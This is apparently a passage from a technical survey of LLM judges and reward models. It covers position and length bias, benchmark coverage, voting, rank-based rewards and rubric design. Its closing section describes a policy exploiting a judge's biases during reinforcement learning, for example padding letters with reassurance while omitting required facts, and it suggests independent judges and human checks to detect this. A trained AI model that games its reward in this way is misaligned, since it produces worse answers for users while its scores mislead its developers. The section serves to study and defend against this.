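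A judge's confidence can fall while its accuracy stays the same. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate a reward model's confidence in the preferred answer as $\sigma(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-))$ before and after a realistic change to the text, such as added typos. They divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops, and fail the model only if the drop is statistically significant and this ratio exceeds a margin the user chooses. For a generative judge, confidence could instead be measured as the share of runs that prefer $y^+$. If typos in the landlord's request reduced the number of runs preferring letter A to letter C from eight out of eight to five, a test of majority verdicts would not detect the change.

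For the last measure, the developer excludes all examples of one kind of task from training, such as writing letters of condolence, and then tests the judge on them.

### Position bias before and after training

Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a test of judges' consistency that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers, so the comparisons resemble those a judge makes when it scores answers from a single policy. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on a pair contradicted each other in this version.

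| Starting model | Fine-tuned judge | Contradictions before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | M-Prometheus-3B | 68.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JudgeLRM-3B | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | M-Prometheus-7B | 81.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeLRM-7B | 81.5 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 76.5 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Critic-8B | 57.3 | 44.0 |

Training helped in five of the six cases, but the most consistent of these judges still gave contradictory verdicts on 44% of pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was only prompted, did so on 25%.

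Feng and colleagues attribute JudgeLRM-3B's decline to biases in the training data, and suggest that the 7-billion-parameter version coped with them better. Their results don't establish this, because the training method could also be responsible. M-Prometheus-3B improved from the same starting model, but it used different data, and JudgeLRM's developers used reinforcement learning without SFT. To separate the two causes, a developer could train two copies of one model by the same method, putting the better answer first in half of the examples for one copy and in most of them for the other.

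SAGE counts random changes in verdict as well as position bias, and a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect result. A steady overall result is also weak evidence that individual verdicts are consistent. Over ten runs with Qwen3-4B, the overall share of contradictions had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points, although the model contradicted itself on 39% of the hard pairs. Human verdicts disagreed on 33% of a sample of hard pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes differences of opinion.

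One remedy is to have the model write its criteria once per question and use them for every pair. This reduced contradictions by 16%, apparently because the models otherwise changed their criteria to suit each pair. A listwise judge gets part of this benefit without a separate step, since it applies one set of criteria to the whole list.

General models also have position bias, and its direction and size vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries and chose the second position both times on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 142 pairs, choosing the second position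 both times on 68 and the first both times on 38. A judge with a small average preference can still contradict itself often, because preferences for the first and second positions cancel out in the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no average preference, yet it contradicted itself on a quarter of SAGE's hard pairs.

### Length and style

*Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the answers' difference in length. This can mislead because the longer answer may be better. RM-Bench provides a cleaner test by presenting the same content in different styles. Each comparison pairs a correct answer with one that contains an inserted error. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the easy comparisons, while the incorrect answer is in the hard ones. A judge that ignored style would score about the same on both.

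| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B (scalar) | 89.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| E-GRM-7B (generative) | 79.5 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| E-GRM-14B (generative) | 82.9 | 68.5 | 14.4 |

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the two generative judges and reported these results in *Reason Only When Needed*. The scalar model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. The table has no results for the generative judges before training, so their smaller gaps could come from the starting models.

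*RM-Distiller* still provides the clearest before-and-after evidence on length bias. Its full method, which uses minimally corrected answers, removed most or all of the bias that ordinary preference pairs had added. This suggests that the data is the main cause, although the method also changed the loss and the test was very small.

### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks contain few open-ended tasks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The 350 ordinary chat pairs that Chen and colleagues list come closest to open-ended judging but make up only about 12% of the test. The 456 difficult chat pairs use prompts designed to mislead the judge.

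RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, of which 129 (10%) are chat. Even for chat prompts, one answer contains a deliberate error, so the judge has to find the error rather than choose between two good answers.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). In most of them, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The subsets cover factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties. Focus is probably the closest to open-ended judging, but no subset mainly tests taste.

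PPE has two parts, Correctness and Preference. Preference is the most useful of these tests for a judge of letters or stories because it records people's choices, but its labels are also the noisiest. Feng and colleagues cite two older preference datasets on which people agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time.

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its 8-billion-parameter judge, Mix-GRM, with other judges on all four benchmarks and on RMB.

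| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| Mix-GRM, 8B | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 |
| FARE-8B | 86.3 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 76.8 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 59.1 |

Both general models have successors, so the best scores today are probably higher. RewardBench can still identify weak judges, but good judges get similar scores on it. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench separate small judges from large general models, but the two general models score within three points of each other on both. Those two models differ clearly only on RMB and PPE, and a different one scores higher on each.

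The RewardBench 2 figures are for pairs of answers, which are easier to judge than the benchmark's usual lists of four. A judge that was right on 92% of pairs would rank the best answer above all three weaker ones only 78% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even when the judge and the benchmark are the same. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 86.0% on RewardBench when its developers tested it and 79.2% when Qian and colleagues did. FARE-8B scored 79.2% on RM-Bench when its developers tested it and 74.1% when Zhang and colleagues did. Differences in prompts, tie rules and the code that extracts the verdict could all contribute to these gaps. A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of 21 judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks.

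### Long research reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. Most of the reports are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The research questions come from two existing benchmarks, and the reports come from 19 families of models and agents. Gemini-2.5-Pro or o3-mini scored each report using the detailed rubric for its question. The team grouped reports on the same question into 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets.

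Answers within a group differ in length by at most 10%, which limits how much a judge can rely on length. Their scores differ by no more than 10 or 30 points out of 100, depending on the source benchmark, so there are no very easy groups. PhD holders and PhD students removed groups where they completely disagreed with the labels. The judges under test don't see the rubrics.

| Model | Best of 2 (%) | Best of 3 (%) | Best of 4 (%) | Full order of 3 (%) | Full order of 4 (%) |
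|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 70.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model (scalar) | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 50.3 | 31.2 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 9.1 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs but fell well behind on longer lists, so a developer who plans to use lists of four should test on lists of that length. The test had only 33 lists of four, though, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 7 points. Prometheus, the only generative model in the test trained specifically to judge, did no better than chance at picking the best report. Gemini-2.5-Flash may have had an advantage, because a related model supplied many of the labels.

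Reordering the reports changed accuracy by as much as 7 points. Scoring reports one at a time was less accurate than comparing them, by an average of 25 points for pairs and 28 for quadruplets. The models gave so many reports an 80 or an 85 that ties were common.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues also examined 52 cases that at least two of three widely used models had misjudged. In 33 of them, the judge had relied on criteria unrelated to the rubric. The test itself partly causes this, since a judge without the rubric has to guess its criteria. The judge lacked some knowledge in four cases, overlooked missing or invented sources in four, and mistook length and tidy structure for depth in four.

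Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with scores on both versions of RewardBench, and the team suggests using RewardBench as a proxy. RewardBench scores may be enough to rule out weak judges, but they wouldn't have predicted GPT-4.1's drop on triplets.

### Pooling several runs

Voting adds up the scores from several independent runs over shuffled lists. The two runs on the rent letters give totals of 15, 13, 12 and 4, which match the human ranking even though the second run got two pairs wrong. The table shows the average scores of Liu and colleagues' judge across several benchmarks.

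| Judge | 1 run | 8 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rejection-sampling fine-tuning only | 67.8 | 69.3 | not reported |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| The same, with a second model selecting traces | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

These gains are smaller when measured against a single run at temperature 0, which scored 69.9 after reinforcement learning. Simple voting over eight sampled runs beats that score by only 0.7 points, and voting over 32 runs beats it by 1.1. With trace selection, the gains rise to 2.1 and 2.9 points. Simple voting therefore mostly makes up for the randomness that sampling introduced.

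On PPE Preference, the most open-ended of the tests, the judge scored 64.7% at temperature 0, 65.3% with simple voting over 32 runs, and 67.2% with selection. On RewardBench, the corresponding scores were 86.0%, 88.5% and 90.4%.

Voting has limited returns because the runs share errors. If the error in each score has variance $v$, and errors in different runs have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs has error variance

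$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, eight runs reduce the variance by 44% and 32 runs by 48%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than half. If the judge always prefers warm letters, every run will overrate letter C.

The second model can help with this because it learned from labels which traces tend to be wrong. Liu and colleagues scored 72.8 when they kept the best 16 of 32 traces, 72.7 when they kept 8, and 71.5 when they kept only the top one, so selection works best when it removes doubtful traces and leaves several to pool.

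Zhang and colleagues' judge writes about 730 tokens per judgment, so judging 1,000 lists would take about 0.7 million tokens with one run, 5.8 million with eight and 23.4 million with 32. Shuffling also increases the compute needed to read the lists, because each new order is a different prompt and the computer can reuse little of its earlier work. Eight runs take eight times as much compute as one careful run and gain less than a point, so eight runs with trace selection look like a better use of compute than 32 without it.

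A judge can also save compute by doing more work only on hard cases. Xue and colleagues' E-GRM first generates several short answers and accepts the most common one if at least 80% agree. Otherwise it generates several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of their benchmark items needed only the short answers. If a judge stopped after three unanimous runs on 58% of lists and ran eight times on the rest, it would average 5.1 runs per list. It would also stop early whenever a shared bias made all three runs agree.

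Pooling different models helps a little more when the models are weak. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a panel of three strong models gave contradictory judgments on 24.5% of hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. On easy pairs, a weaker panel reduced contradictions from 13.3% to 11.6%. Having copies of one model debate usually made the results worse.

### Trained judges and prompted models

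In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash were more accurate with only a prompt, averaging 86.4 and 87.2, than the best trained judge, which averaged 79.4. The trained judge has 8 billion parameters, and the two general models are probably far larger, so the comparison doesn't show whether training helps.

Qian and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. Their judge, JudgePanel, writes a discussion among several imagined evaluators and then a final verdict. They first trained it on about 8,500 discussions in which real models reached verdicts that matched human labels, then used reinforcement learning. Training raised Qwen3-14B from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. The panel of teacher models, which has 260 billion parameters in total, still scored higher on RewardBench (94.5%) but took about twice as long.

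On JudgeBench, RM-Bench and PPE, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model given only a prompt, beat every earlier trained judge that Qian and colleagues tested, including two with 70 billion parameters. Those two scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on RewardBench, the test with the least room for improvement.

Training can also make a judge narrower. Skywork-Critic-70B scored 90.5% on RewardBench but 65.8% on JudgeBench, although JudgeBench is harder for every model. *Long-form RewardBench* found that most fine-tuned generative judges had learned only to choose between two answers. When asked to pick the best of several answers or to score a single one, they largely failed to reply in a readable format.

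A style of reasoning that helps on one kind of task may also hurt on another. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their judge to compare answers on many criteria and another to solve the task itself before judging. After SFT, the many-criteria version scored 1.1 points higher than an ordinary judge on preference tasks but 2.0 points lower on tasks with correct answers. The version that solved the task first scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary judge on correctness but 2.3 points lower on preferences. Reinforcement learning then raised the ordinary judge's accuracy by 4.2 points on correctness but only 0.7 on preferences, so a judge's overall average may rise with little improvement in how well it judges letters.

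A small amount of data from the new domain can improve a judge. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 200 to 500 labelled examples related to each benchmark, which added 3.5 points on JudgeBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench, 2.0 on RewardBench and 1.1 on PPE. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so a developer can keep a separate set for each domain.

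## Using the scores to train another model

Suppose a policy writes four letters announcing the rent increase, and the judge scores them 7, 7, 8 and 7. GRPO takes these scores as rewards, subtracts their average (7.25) and divides by their standard deviation (0.43). The third letter gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

Four scores of 7 would give the policy no training signal. Scores of 7, 7, 8 and 7 would produce the same advantages as 2, 2, 10 and 2, so if the 8 was a mistake, that one-point error would change the policy as much as a real eight-point difference.

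Such errors can be common. If the four letters were equally good and the judge gave each a 7 with probability 80% and an 8 otherwise, 59% of groups would produce a full-sized update by chance alone. Random errors mostly cancel over many groups, so they mainly slow training down, but a judge that consistently adds a point for length keeps pushing the policy toward longer letters.

Ties are also common. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored groups of eight answers by the rubric criteria each one met. Depending on the models and the subject, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers in a group had identical rewards, and all eight rewards were the same in 3% to 8% of groups.

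### Counting wins

A developer can avoid written scores by asking the judge which of two answers is better and using the probability it assigns to its verdict as the reward. But after writing out its reasoning, a judge usually assigns its verdict a probability close to 1. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a judge that rated single answers, with 42% of its probabilities below 0.1 and 46% above 0.9.

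Their method, RRC, counts wins instead of using the probabilities. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer earns 0.1 per win. If answers A to D win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The judge's preferences can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. To remove cycles, the team has the judge vote eight times on each pair, accepts the most lopsided results first, and drops any later result that would complete a cycle.

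In the other version, the judge compares each new answer with eight stored answers, called anchors, that a reference model wrote before training. The reward is again the number of wins.

Wang and colleagues trained judges on the HelpSteer3 preferences, then used those judges to train Llama-3.1-8B on 7,500 open-ended prompts. The table shows results with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before answering. GPT-5 was the final evaluator.

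| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy after SFT) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 |
| Judge's probabilities | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 |

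Little of this gain comes from extra computation. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the probability method scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Giving it as many judge calls as RRC raised its score to 32.8, while counting wins within the group scored 36.4.

The argument that anchors save compute is weaker. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight answers with each other takes 28, so anchors reduce the number of calls only if there are three or fewer anchors. It is unclear why the anchor version still trained faster.

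Within a group, consistent preferences always give four letters 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' further claim that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another. Ranking therefore removes ties, but it can spread four nearly identical letters across the full range of rewards. Anchors preserve more information about the gaps in quality between letters. If the letters beat 7, 6, 6 and 1 of the eight anchors, their advantages are +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71, so most of the update goes into making the bad letter less likely.

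### Reusing earlier answers

RRC's fixed anchors can become too easy as the policy improves. The method in *RankBuffer* (2026) updates them during training. It keeps an ordered list of stored answers for each prompt and ranks new answers in three steps:

1. The judge reads the stored answers, from worst to best, with one new answer, and says where the new answer belongs.
2. If several new answers land in the same gap, the judge ranks them against each other in one further call.
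3. The complete order becomes evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst answer to +1 for the best.

For the rent letters, the stored list might run from a threatening letter to an undated one, a curt one and a complete one. If two new letters fall between the curt one and the complete one, only the two new letters need to be compared directly with each other. A group of eight takes at most 12 calls.

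After each ranking, the method can add a new answer at the top or bottom of the list, or between two stored answers where many new ones have landed. It removes stored answers that have had no new answers next to them for three passes through the data, but always keeps the best and worst. By the end of training, 82% of the stored answers in the top tenth of the quality range were policy-written answers that had beaten everything on the list when they were added.

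The developers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts, with an untrained Qwen3-30B model as the judge and a fixed rubric for each prompt. They compared RankBuffer with methods that score each answer separately and with other ranking methods. They averaged the results across AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench and WritingBench.

| Method | Average score | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) |
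|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, GRPO | 53.1 | 31.4 | 25.0 |
| Separate scores, DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | 53.4 | 31.2 | 24.1 |
| RRC, wins within the group | 57.7 | 104.0 | 200.8 |
| RRC, wins against anchors | 51.6 | 218.9 | – |
| ArenaRL (knockout tournament) | 57.5 | 101.4 | 154.9 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 36.9 | 88.8 |

RankBuffer performed about as well as the best ranking methods while making far fewer calls. It still used 3.5 times as many tokens as separate scoring, because the judge rereads the stored answers for each new answer. The table omits the token count for RRC with anchors because the paper gives the same figure for both versions of RRC, although one made twice as many calls.

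RRC's anchor version did worse here than separate scores, although it was the stronger version in RRC's own paper. RankBuffer had to adapt it, using seven answers from the Nectar dataset as anchors. The anchor version probably did worse because the policy's answers soon became better than most of the anchors, which would have brought the ties back.

But updating the stored answers did not always help. When the list started with Nectar answers, updating it throughout training gave an average of 57.3, compared with 55.0 when the developers froze it after the first pass. When it started with the policy's own answers, updating gave 55.3 and freezing gave 56.5. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

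A simpler fix would be to stop dividing by the standard deviation, so that a one-point difference produces a smaller update than an eight-point one. Dr. GRPO, another variant, does this and also changes how answer length affects the update, but it averaged only 45.6 in the same comparison.

All of these scores should be treated with caution because the same Qwen3-30B model supplied the rewards and graded the trained policies. RankBuffer raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.1 to 82.8, but it is unclear how much of that gain would remain with a different judge.

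### One set of criteria for every answer

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, score each answer separately and try to make the scores comparable. An ordinary judge that reads one letter at a time might prioritize tone for letter C and facts for letter B, so a 7 could mean different things in the same group. Their judge, CE-RM-4B, first writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone. It then scores each answer against that list, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

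They first tried this with a prompted model, Qwen3-Max. Sharing the criteria across answers scored higher than writing new ones for each answer, by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. Those tests have two, four and six answers per prompt, so sharing may help more when there are more answers to compare. However, the tests also differ in other ways.

The team trained the judge with SFT on about 2,200 examples, then with GRPO on about 5,700 preference pairs. GRPO sampling has two stages. The judge first writes four lists of criteria for a prompt, then uses each list to evaluate the preferred answer twice and the rejected answer twice. The four lists and 16 evaluations make 20 texts in all. Each list's reward is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher.

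Suppose one list leads to scores of 8 and 7.5 for letter A, the preferred one, and 6 and 7.5 for letter C. A scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave A an 8 gets 1, because 8 beats both of C's scores, and the one that gave it 7.5 gets 0.5. GRPO compares lists only with other lists, and evaluations only with other evaluations of the same answer. Calculating these rewards requires knowing only which letter is preferred, so the method trains a judge to give scores without human ratings.

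Training made the scores much steadier. When the judge wrote a new list each time, the variance of an answer's score fell from 1.42 to 0.44, which is a drop in standard deviation from about 1.2 points to 0.7. With one list held fixed, the trained judge's variance was 0.18, a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. This last figure is the most relevant because all the answers in a GRPO group share a list. At that level, a good letter should less often gain or lose a full point by chance.

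Hu and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen3-8B on prompts sampled from the Tulu 3 dataset, with eight answers per prompt.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Similar judge, new criteria for each answer | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
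| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because the team trained that judge in a similar way on similar data. Shared criteria added nine points on creative writing, where each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points. With four answers per prompt, averaging four evaluations of each answer instead of using one also raised the creative-writing score, from 42.9 to 48.0.

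Neither RRC nor RankBuffer uses CE-RM as a baseline. But RankBuffer's separate-scoring baselines used one fixed rubric per prompt, and ranking still beat them by about four points. Ranking therefore seems to help beyond the benefit of shared criteria, at least when the judge has had no special training.

### Do more accurate judges train better policies?

A judge's accuracy on labelled pairs only partly predicts how useful it will be. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, generative judges were clearly better than scalar models at picking the better of two answers. But when the team used the probabilities of its 3-billion-parameter judge as rewards, the policy scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5 with the scalar model.

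Zhang and colleagues studied this question more directly by using GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, worked from a prompt and a weighted rubric for each question. The standard prompt asked for a critique and then a true-or-false verdict on one criterion. They changed one part of this setup at a time.

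GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied no rewards, graded the trained policies on four test sets. The team measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers by comparing the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100, averaged over both policies and all four test sets.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Policy change with Qwen2.5-3B | Policy change with GPT-OSS-20B | Judge's accuracy |
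|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | +0.4 | +1.1 | mostly higher for the small judge, lower for the large one |
| Critique after the verdict instead of before | +1.8 | about 0 | best of three options in 5 of 8 settings |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | −1.2 | −0.4 | lower in 7 of 8 settings |

Accuracy and usefulness for training clearly diverged only for GPT-OSS-20B. It was less accurate in all four settings when it gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts, yet policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also produced fewer ties, which probably explains the gain. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the team checked verdicts against a majority vote but measured ratings by their distance from an average rating.

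The result for critiques may not contradict the case for reasoning before scoring, because the benefit of putting the verdict first came almost entirely from the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a faulty critique can mislead a weak model. Each verdict also concerned one criterion, such as whether a letter gives a starting date, which takes less reasoning than judging whole letters.

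Frequent ties between rewards also did surprisingly little harm to training. When Qwen2.5-3B judged all the criteria at once on science questions, 34% of the groups from Qwen3-1.7B had eight identical rewards, up from 3%. The policy's scores on the two science tests fell by 1.1 and 2.2 points.

These experiments used small policies and had no human labels. GPT-OSS-120B, which helped supply the reference verdicts, is closely related to one of the judges. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence from R-Align, and weaker evidence from STEP-GRM, that accuracy is not all that matters in a judge.

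A developer can test a judge's usefulness before training a policy on its scores by letting it choose among several answers from the untrained policy and having an independent model grade the choices. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the answers chosen from sets of four scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and those chosen from sets of 40 scored 17.2 points higher. Their judges saw the same rubrics as the grader, so a judge without a rubric would probably produce smaller gains. If a judge's choices are no better than random ones, its scores are unlikely to help in GRPO.

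### Better rubrics

A poor rubric can make a capable judge worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from JudgeBench. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one it had written from the prompt alone. Their own method raised its accuracy to 73.3%.

A model first reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then writes criteria for judging them. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Gives the necessary information" would apply to most rent letters, so it might become "states the new rent" and "gives the starting date". The method drops criteria that repeat others or that favour a weak model's answer over GPT-4o's. The check against GPT-4o needs no human labels, but it could keep a criterion that merely describes GPT-4o's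 style.

The last step sets the weights. "Polite" and "considerate" tend to be true of the same letters, so equal weights would count tone twice. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's results, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose the results for the two tone criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third criterion about the date is unrelated to them, and all three have a variance of 1. Each tone criterion then gets a weight of about 0.75 and the date gets 1, so the combined weight of tone falls from 2 to 1.5.

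Shen and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with GPT-OSS-120B checking the criteria. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are weak evidence of a better policy, because each method's reward is based on its own rubrics and a reward that starts low has more room to rise.

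The benchmark results are more convincing. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant tasks, the two policies scored 82.8% and 71.1%, each the best result for that model among the methods compared. On HealthBench-Hard, where doctors wrote the criteria, the team reports that Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. The training prompts were general conversations, so what the policy learned apparently also helps with medical questions.

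### When the policy exploits the judge

Shen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can amplify even small, systematic errors in a judge's scores. Suppose a judge slightly overrates letters that end with a warm paragraph. Some of the policy's letters will end that way by chance and earn higher rewards, so the policy will write more of them. Eventually every letter may end with three sentences of reassurance but still omit the starting date.

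The problem tends to grow during training. Suppose differences in real quality within a group have standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the judge's bias adds independent differences with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The bias then accounts for this share of the variance in scores:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}.$$

If $\sigma_q$ is 1 point and $\sigma_b$ is 0.5, the share due to bias is 20%. Once the policy has learned to avoid obvious faults, its letters may differ less in quality. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.25 and the bias stays the same, the share rises to 80%. GRPO rescales the scores in every group, so the updates don't shrink as the differences in quality disappear.

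In the training curves, the judge's average score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality levels off and then falls. Answers often become longer or more alike, and stock phrases become more common. Rewards and quality diverged in this way under one of the judges in the R-Align experiments. By contrast, Hu and colleagues tracked both curves for CE-RM-4B and report stable improvement over 250 training steps.

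This warning sign doesn't appear with rewards based only on rank within the group. The average number of wins among eight answers is always 3.5, and RankBuffer's rank rewards always average zero, however good the answers are. A developer who uses these methods therefore needs another measure from the start.

The usual first response is to add the policy's recent answers, with new labels, to the judge's training data. Without such examples, the judge may not penalise an answer that gives three sentences of reassurance in place of a date. In RLLM's maths experiments, training the judge on the policy's own answers added 1.5 points, but the policy produced those answers before it was trained, so the result doesn't show how much newer ones would add.

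The policy changes as it trains, so the developer may have to retrain the judge several times. A new judge that is uniformly harsher does no harm in GRPO, but a reward curve that spans both judges is meaningless. It is safer to rescore a fixed set of old answers with each new judge. RRC, RankBuffer and CE-RM all keep the judge fixed while the policy trains, so they don't measure how much retraining would help.

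Developers can use a second judge that never supplies rewards to detect when the first judge's scores have stopped reflecting quality. The second judge should come from a different model family, since related models may share the bias that the policy is exploiting. Zhang and colleagues kept their grader out of training but chose one related to GPT-OSS-20B, so it only partly meets these requirements. Developers should also avoid repeatedly using the second judge to choose checkpoints, because that would gradually select policies that exploit its biases too.

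People still need to check some answers, because both judges may miss the same flaws. One way is to show people an old and a new answer to the same prompt, in random order and without labels. With 100 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so this check can detect a 60% preference for the new answers but not a 52% one. Pairs from randomly chosen prompts give a fair estimate of overall progress. To find out early whether the model is exploiting the judge, people should also look at the prompts where the judge's score has risen most and those where the two judges disagree.
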